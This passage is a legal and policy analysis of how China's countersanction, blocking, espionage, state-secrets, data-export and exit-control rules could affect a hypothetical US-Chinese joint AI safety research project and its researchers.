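The justice ministry had made two findings under the decree by late August 2026, according to the law firm CMS's note *State Council Decree 835*. Both concerned European Union subsidy investigations, one into the scanner maker Nuctech and the other into the online retailer JD.com. The ministry objected to EU demands for information held in China. CMS found no public record of a prohibition order, a malicious entity listing or an exemption.

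A companion supply-chain regulation, Decree 834, lets officials investigate foreign entities that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies or take discriminatory measures that cause them substantial harm, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). An academic is an unlikely target. The decree would matter more to a US cloud provider that cut off a Chinese AI company's computing, and the dispute could also affect a joint project that rented computing from the same provider.

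### The first blocking order

On May 2, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) ordered people in China not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, which the United States had put on the SDN List for allegedly trading in Iranian oil. *从制度到实践* (解, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, describes the order as prohibiting anyone from recognizing, enforcing or complying with the listings, asset freezes and bans on dealings. Reed Smith, another law firm, describes it as binding Chinese citizens, legal persons and organizations.

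The order was the first under rules the ministry had issued more than five years earlier. MOFCOM's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) covers foreign measures that interfere with normal economic, trade and related dealings between China and a third country. Chinese citizens and organizations that encounter such a measure must report it within 30 days.

Because of the third-country requirement, the rules would not cover a ban on dealings between the US university and the Beijing institute. They might cover a Singapore data center that refused to rent computing power to the institute because of US sanctions. It is less clear whether they would cover a Singapore university that withdrew from a joint paper, since writing a paper is not obviously an economic activity.

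CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) quotes lawyers who advise that ending a deal does not violate the blocking order if sanctions have made the deal impossible to perform normally, but who warn against refusing transactions that could still go ahead. Under that approach, a partner could defend stopping a payment that no bank would process, but would find it harder to defend leaving emails unanswered.

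### Scholars and research bodies on China's lists

China has sanctioned academics and research institutes both before and after it passed the 2021 law. In March 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, and several scholars who had written about Xinjiang, including Adrian Zenz and Joanne Smith Finley. In December 2022 it sanctioned Miles Yu, a historian at the US Naval Academy who had advised the State Department on China. In April 2023 it restricted Chinese universities, among others, from cooperating with the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that had given an award to Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen.

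On August 5, 2026, China's commerce ministry banned dealings with six US organizations that it accused of supporting US sanctions over forced labor in Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). One was Verité, which studies working conditions. The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026), accused it of fabricating a report on cotton production. Another was Altana, a company that uses AI to trace supply chains. The newspaper said Altana had helped US customs officers.

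There appears to be no public case of China listing an individual AI researcher for AI research. The cases of Altana and TechInsights come fairly close. TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes apart chips, including Chinese AI chips, to study how they were made. China added the firm to its unreliable entity list in October 2025, according to CGTN's *China sanctions foreign firms over actions harming national interests* (2025).

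The Verité case suggests how an AI researcher could end up on a list. If a US professor published evidence that a Beijing institute worked for the military, and the Commerce Department relied on it to put the institute on the Entity List, China could say that the professor had indirectly taken part in the measure. Research on the safety of Chinese models could carry a similar risk. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the US government told its civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI products, and that China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. An American whose tests had supported that ban might be an obvious target.

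So far China has chosen its targets narrowly. The August order did not freeze the six organizations' property or bar their staff from China, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) called the measures "targeted and potentially reversible." But Chinese officials already treat limits on research as discrimination. When the US Department of War added Chinese research institutions to a list in July 2026, MOFCOM accused the United States of "weaponizing" scientific cooperation. In a war, China could apply the same powers to every US university that cut ties with a blocked institute.

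### A US university with a campus in China

Suppose the US university in the joint project has a Shanghai campus that is a separate Chinese legal entity, as NYU Shanghai is. The campus has agreed to pay the Beijing institute's computing costs with the foundation's money. OFAC then blocks the institute, and managers in California tell the campus to stop paying and leave the project.

Under US law, the managers have no choice about the money. The campus is a Chinese entity, so it may not be a US person, but its American employees and the university that funds it are. OFAC could fine the employees or the university for continuing to help the institute without a license.

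The institute could sue the campus and the university in a Chinese court under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, arguing that they had carried out a discriminatory measure and left it with a bill for computing time. Reed Smith (2021) pointed out that the 2021 law does not define organizations "within" China. A separately incorporated campus clearly qualifies, but a small office with no separate legal identity might not. This matters more for the duty to carry out China's countermeasures than for the lawsuit, since Article 12 applies to "any" organization.

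If the institute won, the university would need an OFAC license to pay the damages, because paying a blocked institute is a prohibited transfer. The Chinese court could instead take the money from the campus's bank account.

Officials could also summon the campus's managers and order them to reverse the decision. If the justice ministry found the US order improper and issued a prohibition order, the campus would have to resume the project or risk losing its right to exchange data with California. Its staff could also face limits on leaving China.

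Either government can resolve the conflict by granting permission. An OFAC license to continue the project would remove the reason for ending it, though OFAC would be unlikely to grant one during a war. China's justice ministry could allow the campus to follow US sanctions. On the decree's plain text, only Chinese citizens and organizations may apply for this permission, so the campus could apply but the university in California could not. By applying, the campus would also reveal to Chinese officials that it intended to follow US sanctions.

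The university could not count on Chinese law as a defense in the United States. In 2001 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to dismiss charges against executives accused of selling water-treatment chemicals to Cuba through Canada and Britain. The executives argued that foreign laws forbade them to follow the US embargo, but the judge noted that those laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. A prohibition order requiring the campus to resume a particular project would support this defense better, but no court has tested one.

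The university could reduce the risk by signing a separate short contract for each stage of the work, so that the project could end after any stage without a cancellation. If OFAC blocked the institute partway through a stage, the university should stop only what US law prohibits, because each unnecessary cancellation could add to the institute's claim in China. A university with no campus, staff or money in China would face much less risk, although its researchers could still lose their visas.

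### How the Chinese and US rules compare

The table compares China's rules with US blocking sanctions under IEEPA.

| | US blocking sanctions | China's countersanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The President declares an emergency and signs an order; OFAC lists those who meet its terms | A ministry decides that someone helped impose a discriminatory measure or harmed China's interests |
| Affiliates | Companies that blocked persons own by half or more | Organizations that a listed person controls or helped to set up or run, if a ministry decides to include them |
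| Clarity | Detailed regulations and public guidance, with some disputed terms | Broad terms and little guidance |
| Permission | General and specific licenses | Individual applications |
| Appeal | Request to OFAC; lawsuit in a US court | Request to the ministry; no lawsuit against a listing |
| Penalties | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations | Lawsuits, fines, and limits on trade, data and travel |

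Chinese and US law differ especially in how a listed person can appeal. Under China's 2021 law, a ministry's decision to list someone is final, and Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits against final decisions, as Conventus Law (2021) explains. A listed professor can ask the ministry to reconsider, but under Decree 803 the request should show that the professor has changed their behavior and undone its effects. For someone listed over a research paper, that could mean retracting the paper. US judges usually defer to OFAC, but they can order it to remove a name from its sanctions list, and they have protected some Americans who wanted to speak with sanctioned people.

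Other governments also try to block US sanctions. The European Union, for example, has had a law against complying with certain US sanctions since 1996. Chinese officials describe their own rules as defensive, and without some such rule, a Chinese institute that had broken no Chinese law could lose its foreign partners because of a decision in Washington. This is a fair argument for letting the institute recover its costs, but it does not justify punishing a scholar for a report or extending the penalty to the scholar's family.

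China often adds foreign organizations to its trade and export-control lists, but there are few publicly known cases of it punishing anyone for following foreign sanctions. The database Global Trade Alert (2025) counts 84 Chinese measures affecting the United States since January 2023, including additions to these lists. White & Case knows of only one publicly reported lawsuit for damages under Article 12. The United States has imprisoned people for violating sanctions, so a university facing both countries' rules today would probably put the US rules first. That choice would be harder in a war, when the university's staff in Shanghai might need Chinese permission to go home.

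## China's espionage, secrecy and exit rules

China aims its countersanctions mainly at foreigners who cut ties with Chinese partners. Chinese researchers who keep their ties with foreign partners face risks under other laws, which cover espionage, state secrets, data, technology exports and leaving the country. These laws apply whether or not the United States has sanctioned anyone.

In the joint project, the Beijing partner probably faces more personal risk than the US researcher. Both countries can imprison people for life for giving secrets to a foreign government, but Chinese law also covers unclassified information given to an ordinary foreign university, and officials can decide afterward that something was secret. The partner also lives in China, where state security officers can question them, search their laptop and stop them at the airport. The US researcher faces those powers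 only when visiting.

### What counts as espionage

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect that July. The old law covered state secrets and intelligence. The revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests," as worded in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The revised law does not define national security or interests.

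Under Article 4, the recipient can be an ordinary overseas institution as well as a spy agency. The article also covers people the institution has "instigated or funded" and Chinese people acting "in collusion" with it. A US university is an overseas institution, and the foundation's money for computing could make the Beijing institute look like a body the foundation has funded.

The law covers stealing or spying out information related to national security, and illegally buying or providing it. News reports sometimes overstate the change. Inquirer's *China approves wide-ranging expansion of counter-espionage law* described it as a ban on transferring any such information. The partner could argue that sending a file is illegal only if some other rule forbids it, such as the rules on secrets or technology exports. But officials could reject that argument because the definition also includes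 "other espionage activities."

With approval from a city-level security official, officers can inspect a person's electronic devices and software and copy documents and data. They can question a suspect for up to 8 hours, or 24 in complex cases. Anyone with relevant evidence must provide it truthfully. In the joint project, the partner might have to hand over their own files, along with the US researcher's unpublished code and any unreleased weights.

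The law also creates two kinds of exit ban. The Ministry of State Security can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if it thinks the person may harm national security once abroad, even if it suspects no crime. Provincial officers can impose an exit ban on anyone they suspect of espionage, including a visiting American. For espionage too minor to prosecute, officers can detain a person for up to 15 days and impose a fine, usually no more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000).

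### Criminal penalties in peace and war

Prosecutors can bring more serious cases under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence to a person or organization abroad. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, with less for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave.

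In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters that bear on national security and interests and either are not public or should not be public under other rules. Sending such material over the internet counts as providing it. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to call a table of test results intelligence if the institute had already posted it online, but the same table could qualify if the partner emailed it to California a month before publication.

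Article 111 has no separate wartime sentence, though a judge could treat the same leak as more serious during a war. Some other articles do have wartime provisions. Under Article 112, supplying an enemy with weapons or military materials in wartime normally carries ten years to life in prison. It is unclear whether software for a military system would count as military materials.

Soldiers who leak military secrets normally face up to five years in prison in peacetime. In wartime they face five to ten years, or up to life in especially serious cases. These penalties can also apply to civilians carrying out military tasks, so an AI researcher whom the army assigned to a war project could be at risk. For these offenses, wartime begins when troops receive combat orders or the enemy attacks by surprise, even if nobody has declared war.

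Chinese criminal procedure has long given suspects in national security cases little protection. Investigators can hold them away from home for up to six months before a formal arrest, and can refuse requests to see a lawyer. Courts hear cases involving state secrets in closed session.

### State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law on February 27, 2024, and the new version took effect on May 1, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The revision kept the existing definition of a state secret. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) gives that definition as a matter that bears on national security and interests and that officials have restricted, through a legal procedure, to certain people for a certain time. The definition covers several fields, including science and technology.

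A researcher may not find out that information is a state secret until an investigation begins, although the formal requirement that someone classify it should protect researchers. The Counter-Espionage Law lets secrecy officials determine during a case whether something is a state secret, and the 2001 court interpretation covers unmarked material if the sender should have known that it bore on national security. Xue Feng, an American geologist, received an eight-year sentence in 2010 over a commercial database of Chinese oil wells that officials reportedly classified only after he arranged its sale.

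The 2024 revision also requires government agencies and work units to protect "work secrets." Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include 'work secrets'* describes these as matters that are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects if leaked." CBL Translations' *China Law Library* says that agencies can change what counts through later rules, but that work secrets get weaker protection because leaking them does less harm. A draft testing standard that the Beijing institute wrote for a ministry could be a work secret. If it also concerned national security, prosecutors might treat it as intelligence under Article 111.

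Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. It is less likely to affect a start-up with no government work than an institute that advises ministries. Staff who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad, and travel limits can continue for a period after they leave the job.

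### Sending data and technology abroad

The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts exports of "important data," meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. An organization normally has to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Fines can reach 10 million yuan.

Under more favorable rules from March 2024, researchers can send data from academic cooperation out of China without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. For the assessment rules, they do not have to treat data as important unless officials have told them it is important or announced that it is. This exemption could cover much of the joint project if the team tests models with invented prompts, but it does not override the laws on espionage and state secrets.

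The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires licenses for listed military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technical data. Giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside China can count as an export, as it can under the US deemed-export rules. A catch-all provision also requires a license for an unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may endanger China's national security and interests. The provision is broader than the US rules on particular weapons and military intelligence uses, and leaves the partner to guess what the commerce ministry considers dangerous.

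A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese organizations may not export or may export only with a license. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China's commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies, including personalized recommendation and some speech systems. The 2025 edition has no general entry for language model weights. The export rules apply to technology that leaves China through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation," and it is debatable whether an unpaid academic study counts as such cooperation.

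| Material | Data rules | Technology-export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could apply if the model can reproduce personal information or important data from its training | License needed if the model uses a listed technology, or if the catch-all applies |
| Testing code | Seldom apply | Usually no license, except for some encryption or other listed technology |
| Test results | Apply if they contain personal information or important data | Usually no license, unless they reveal how to build a listed technology |

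The rules are also unclear about what counts as sending technology or data abroad. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies to ask whether remote access, conversation or carrying a device abroad could transfer controlled technology or data. A video call about how the institute trained its model could therefore need as much care as an email with the code attached.

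China's rules on software vulnerabilities could also block some safety warnings. Since September 2021, they have barred researchers from sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a prompt that makes an AI model misbehave counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the Chinese partner could report a flaw in a US company's model to that company, but could not tell the US researcher about a flaw in a Chinese model before it is disclosed.

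Even reporting a software flaw to its maker can get a Chinese company into trouble. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the US-based foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

A regulation on outbound investment, in force since July 1, 2026, adds checks for people moving a business abroad. 解 and colleagues explain that it brings individual residents into the same framework as companies, and they advise investors to check for data-security and technology-export risks. The regulation matters more to a founder moving an AI start-up to Singapore than to a scientist writing a paper.

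### Prosecutions and warnings involving scholars

Chinese courts have punished the academic exchange of material that looks harmless to outsiders. Xu Zerong, an Oxford-educated scholar in Guangzhou, copied 1950s books about the Korean War and sent them to a researcher in South Korea. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to 13 years in prison for supplying secrets and illegal publishing. He was released in 2011.

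China has also detained foreign scholars. In September 2019 officers detained Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian who was in Beijing at the invitation of a state research academy. China's foreign ministry said they had found material involving state secrets in his hotel room. He went home after about two months. In June 2026 China detained Min Zin, a US political analyst, in the southwestern province of Yunnan. Washington says China is holding him improperly, while Beijing says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

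The Ministry of State Security uses espionage cases as warnings. In 2023 Chinese state media publicized the case of a defense researcher surnamed Hou, whom officials accused of passing secrets to US intelligence after a stay as a visiting scholar at an American university. The ministry has also warned repeatedly that foreign agents pose as academics or offer paid consulting. There appears to be no public case of China prosecuting someone for joint work on AI safety. Still, a project that combines foreign money, unpublished results and meetings abroad has several features that the ministry tells people to report.

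### Travel controls on AI staff

For years, China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state firms. Press reports since early 2025 describe similar limits on AI staff at private companies, but nearly all of them rely on unnamed sources.

In one of the first reports, the Wall Street Journal said in 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such visits outright. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March 2025 and lists data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons.

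The evidence on surrendered passports is weaker. The Information, a US technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the practice had spread, and credited Bloomberg. But the Bloomberg report, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), mentions held passports only in connection with state enterprises and Communist Party officials.

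In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two co-founders of the AI company Manus, from leaving the country. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China's economic planning agency called the two men to Beijing and told them of the ban after questioning them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. In April the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

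Bloomberg reported on May 26 that selected AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

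In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that relayed the report, said it was unclear how many families this affected. Officials do not appear to have confirmed any of these company-level controls. Some probably exist, since several reports are consistent, but nobody outside the government knows how many researchers they cover.

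### The 2026 exit regulation

The government has openly published one relevant measure, Decree 841, a regulation on entering and leaving China that took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), contains two grounds for an exit ban that could affect AI researchers:

- The commerce ministry and other national bodies may bar citizens who have violated export-control or technology-export rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum length for the ban.
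- Officials may bar citizens whose unlawful conduct abroad endangered national security, for six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026), a human rights organization, draws attention to the role of Chinese embassies and provincial governments in these decisions.

The second ground could affect a Chinese doctoral student in the US researcher's laboratory. If Chinese officials decided that the student's work in California was unlawful and endangered China, they could prevent the student from returning to the laboratory after a holiday at home.

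Officials normally have to give the person written reasons for the exit ban and explain how to challenge it. They can withhold this information if disclosing it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, the cases where an AI researcher would most need an explanation.

Experts disagree about when the technology clause applies. Song and Guan conclude that it requires an actual violation, and that officials cannot ban people from leaving because of their occupation or employer alone. CISTEC, the Japanese trade-security body, reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders, even when nobody has broken export-control rules. The clause's wording supports Song and Guan's reading. But an older law, in force since 2013, lets national ministries stop a citizen from leaving if they "may" endanger national security, with no violation required, so the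 new clause's narrower wording gives researchers little protection.

China's immigration agency told Global Times that the decree would not affect normal study or business travel. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at a police university added that the decree did not target academic exchanges, and compared it to the US government's power to refuse passports on security grounds. The comparison is partly fair, but Americans can challenge a refusal in an independent court. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that security offenses "can be vaguely defined" and that outsiders would learn the decree's reach only from cases. The agency's assurance may be accurate for most travelers but give a senior AI researcher little reassurance.

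### What defense mobilization would add

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the legislature's Standing Committee order full or partial mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, even without a declaration of war. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so a conflict over the island would qualify.

In mobilized areas, the government could take control of telecommunications, information networks, publishing and trade, and restrict people's movements. It could, for example, block all video calls between Beijing and California without accusing any researcher of wrongdoing. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 could be required to perform defense service, with some exemptions, and reservists due for call-up would need permission to leave their registered area.

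The government could also requisition civilian equipment, including the institute's computing cluster. If the army took over the cluster while the foundation was still paying for it, the foundation's money could support Chinese military work, and the US researcher's technical help could break US rules on supporting Chinese military intelligence.

### The Beijing partner's position

Today the partner could probably talk to the US researcher about published work at little risk. For everything else, the safest first step would be to get the institute's written approval for the project, its foreign funding and the types of material that may leave China. That approval would not bind the security ministry, but it would help show that the partner had not acted secretly.

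Testing code and results based on invented prompts would be the easiest to send. The partner should be more careful with results about Chinese models that the government or army uses, since a list of their weaknesses could count as intelligence. If the team wanted to share the weights of a model the institute had trained, the institute should ask the commerce ministry whether the weights needed an export license. Chinese companies regularly publish model weights, which makes it harder to argue that all weights are sensitive. But publication is no defense if the weights or results contain a state secret.

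The joint paper would need checks before submission. If government-funded data must accompany a paper in a foreign journal, rules from 2018 require the researchers to give the data to their institution before publication. The institute would probably also review the paper for secrets, which could make the authors miss a conference deadline.

To attend the meeting in Singapore, the partner would need a passport, the institute's permission and, if they were on the reported list of important AI staff, government approval. Taking a laptop with unpublished files out of China could count as an export. When the partner returned, officers could inspect the laptop and ask what the two researchers had discussed.

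In a war, the same acts would carry more risk even if the rules did not change. Officials could see an exchange they had tolerated for years as help to an enemy, and the institute would have strong reasons to end it before they did. The US researcher could not judge that danger from California and should let the partner decide what to send. A message pressing for unpublished results could hurt the partner, because prosecutors could use it as evidence that a foreigner had "instigated" the transfer.
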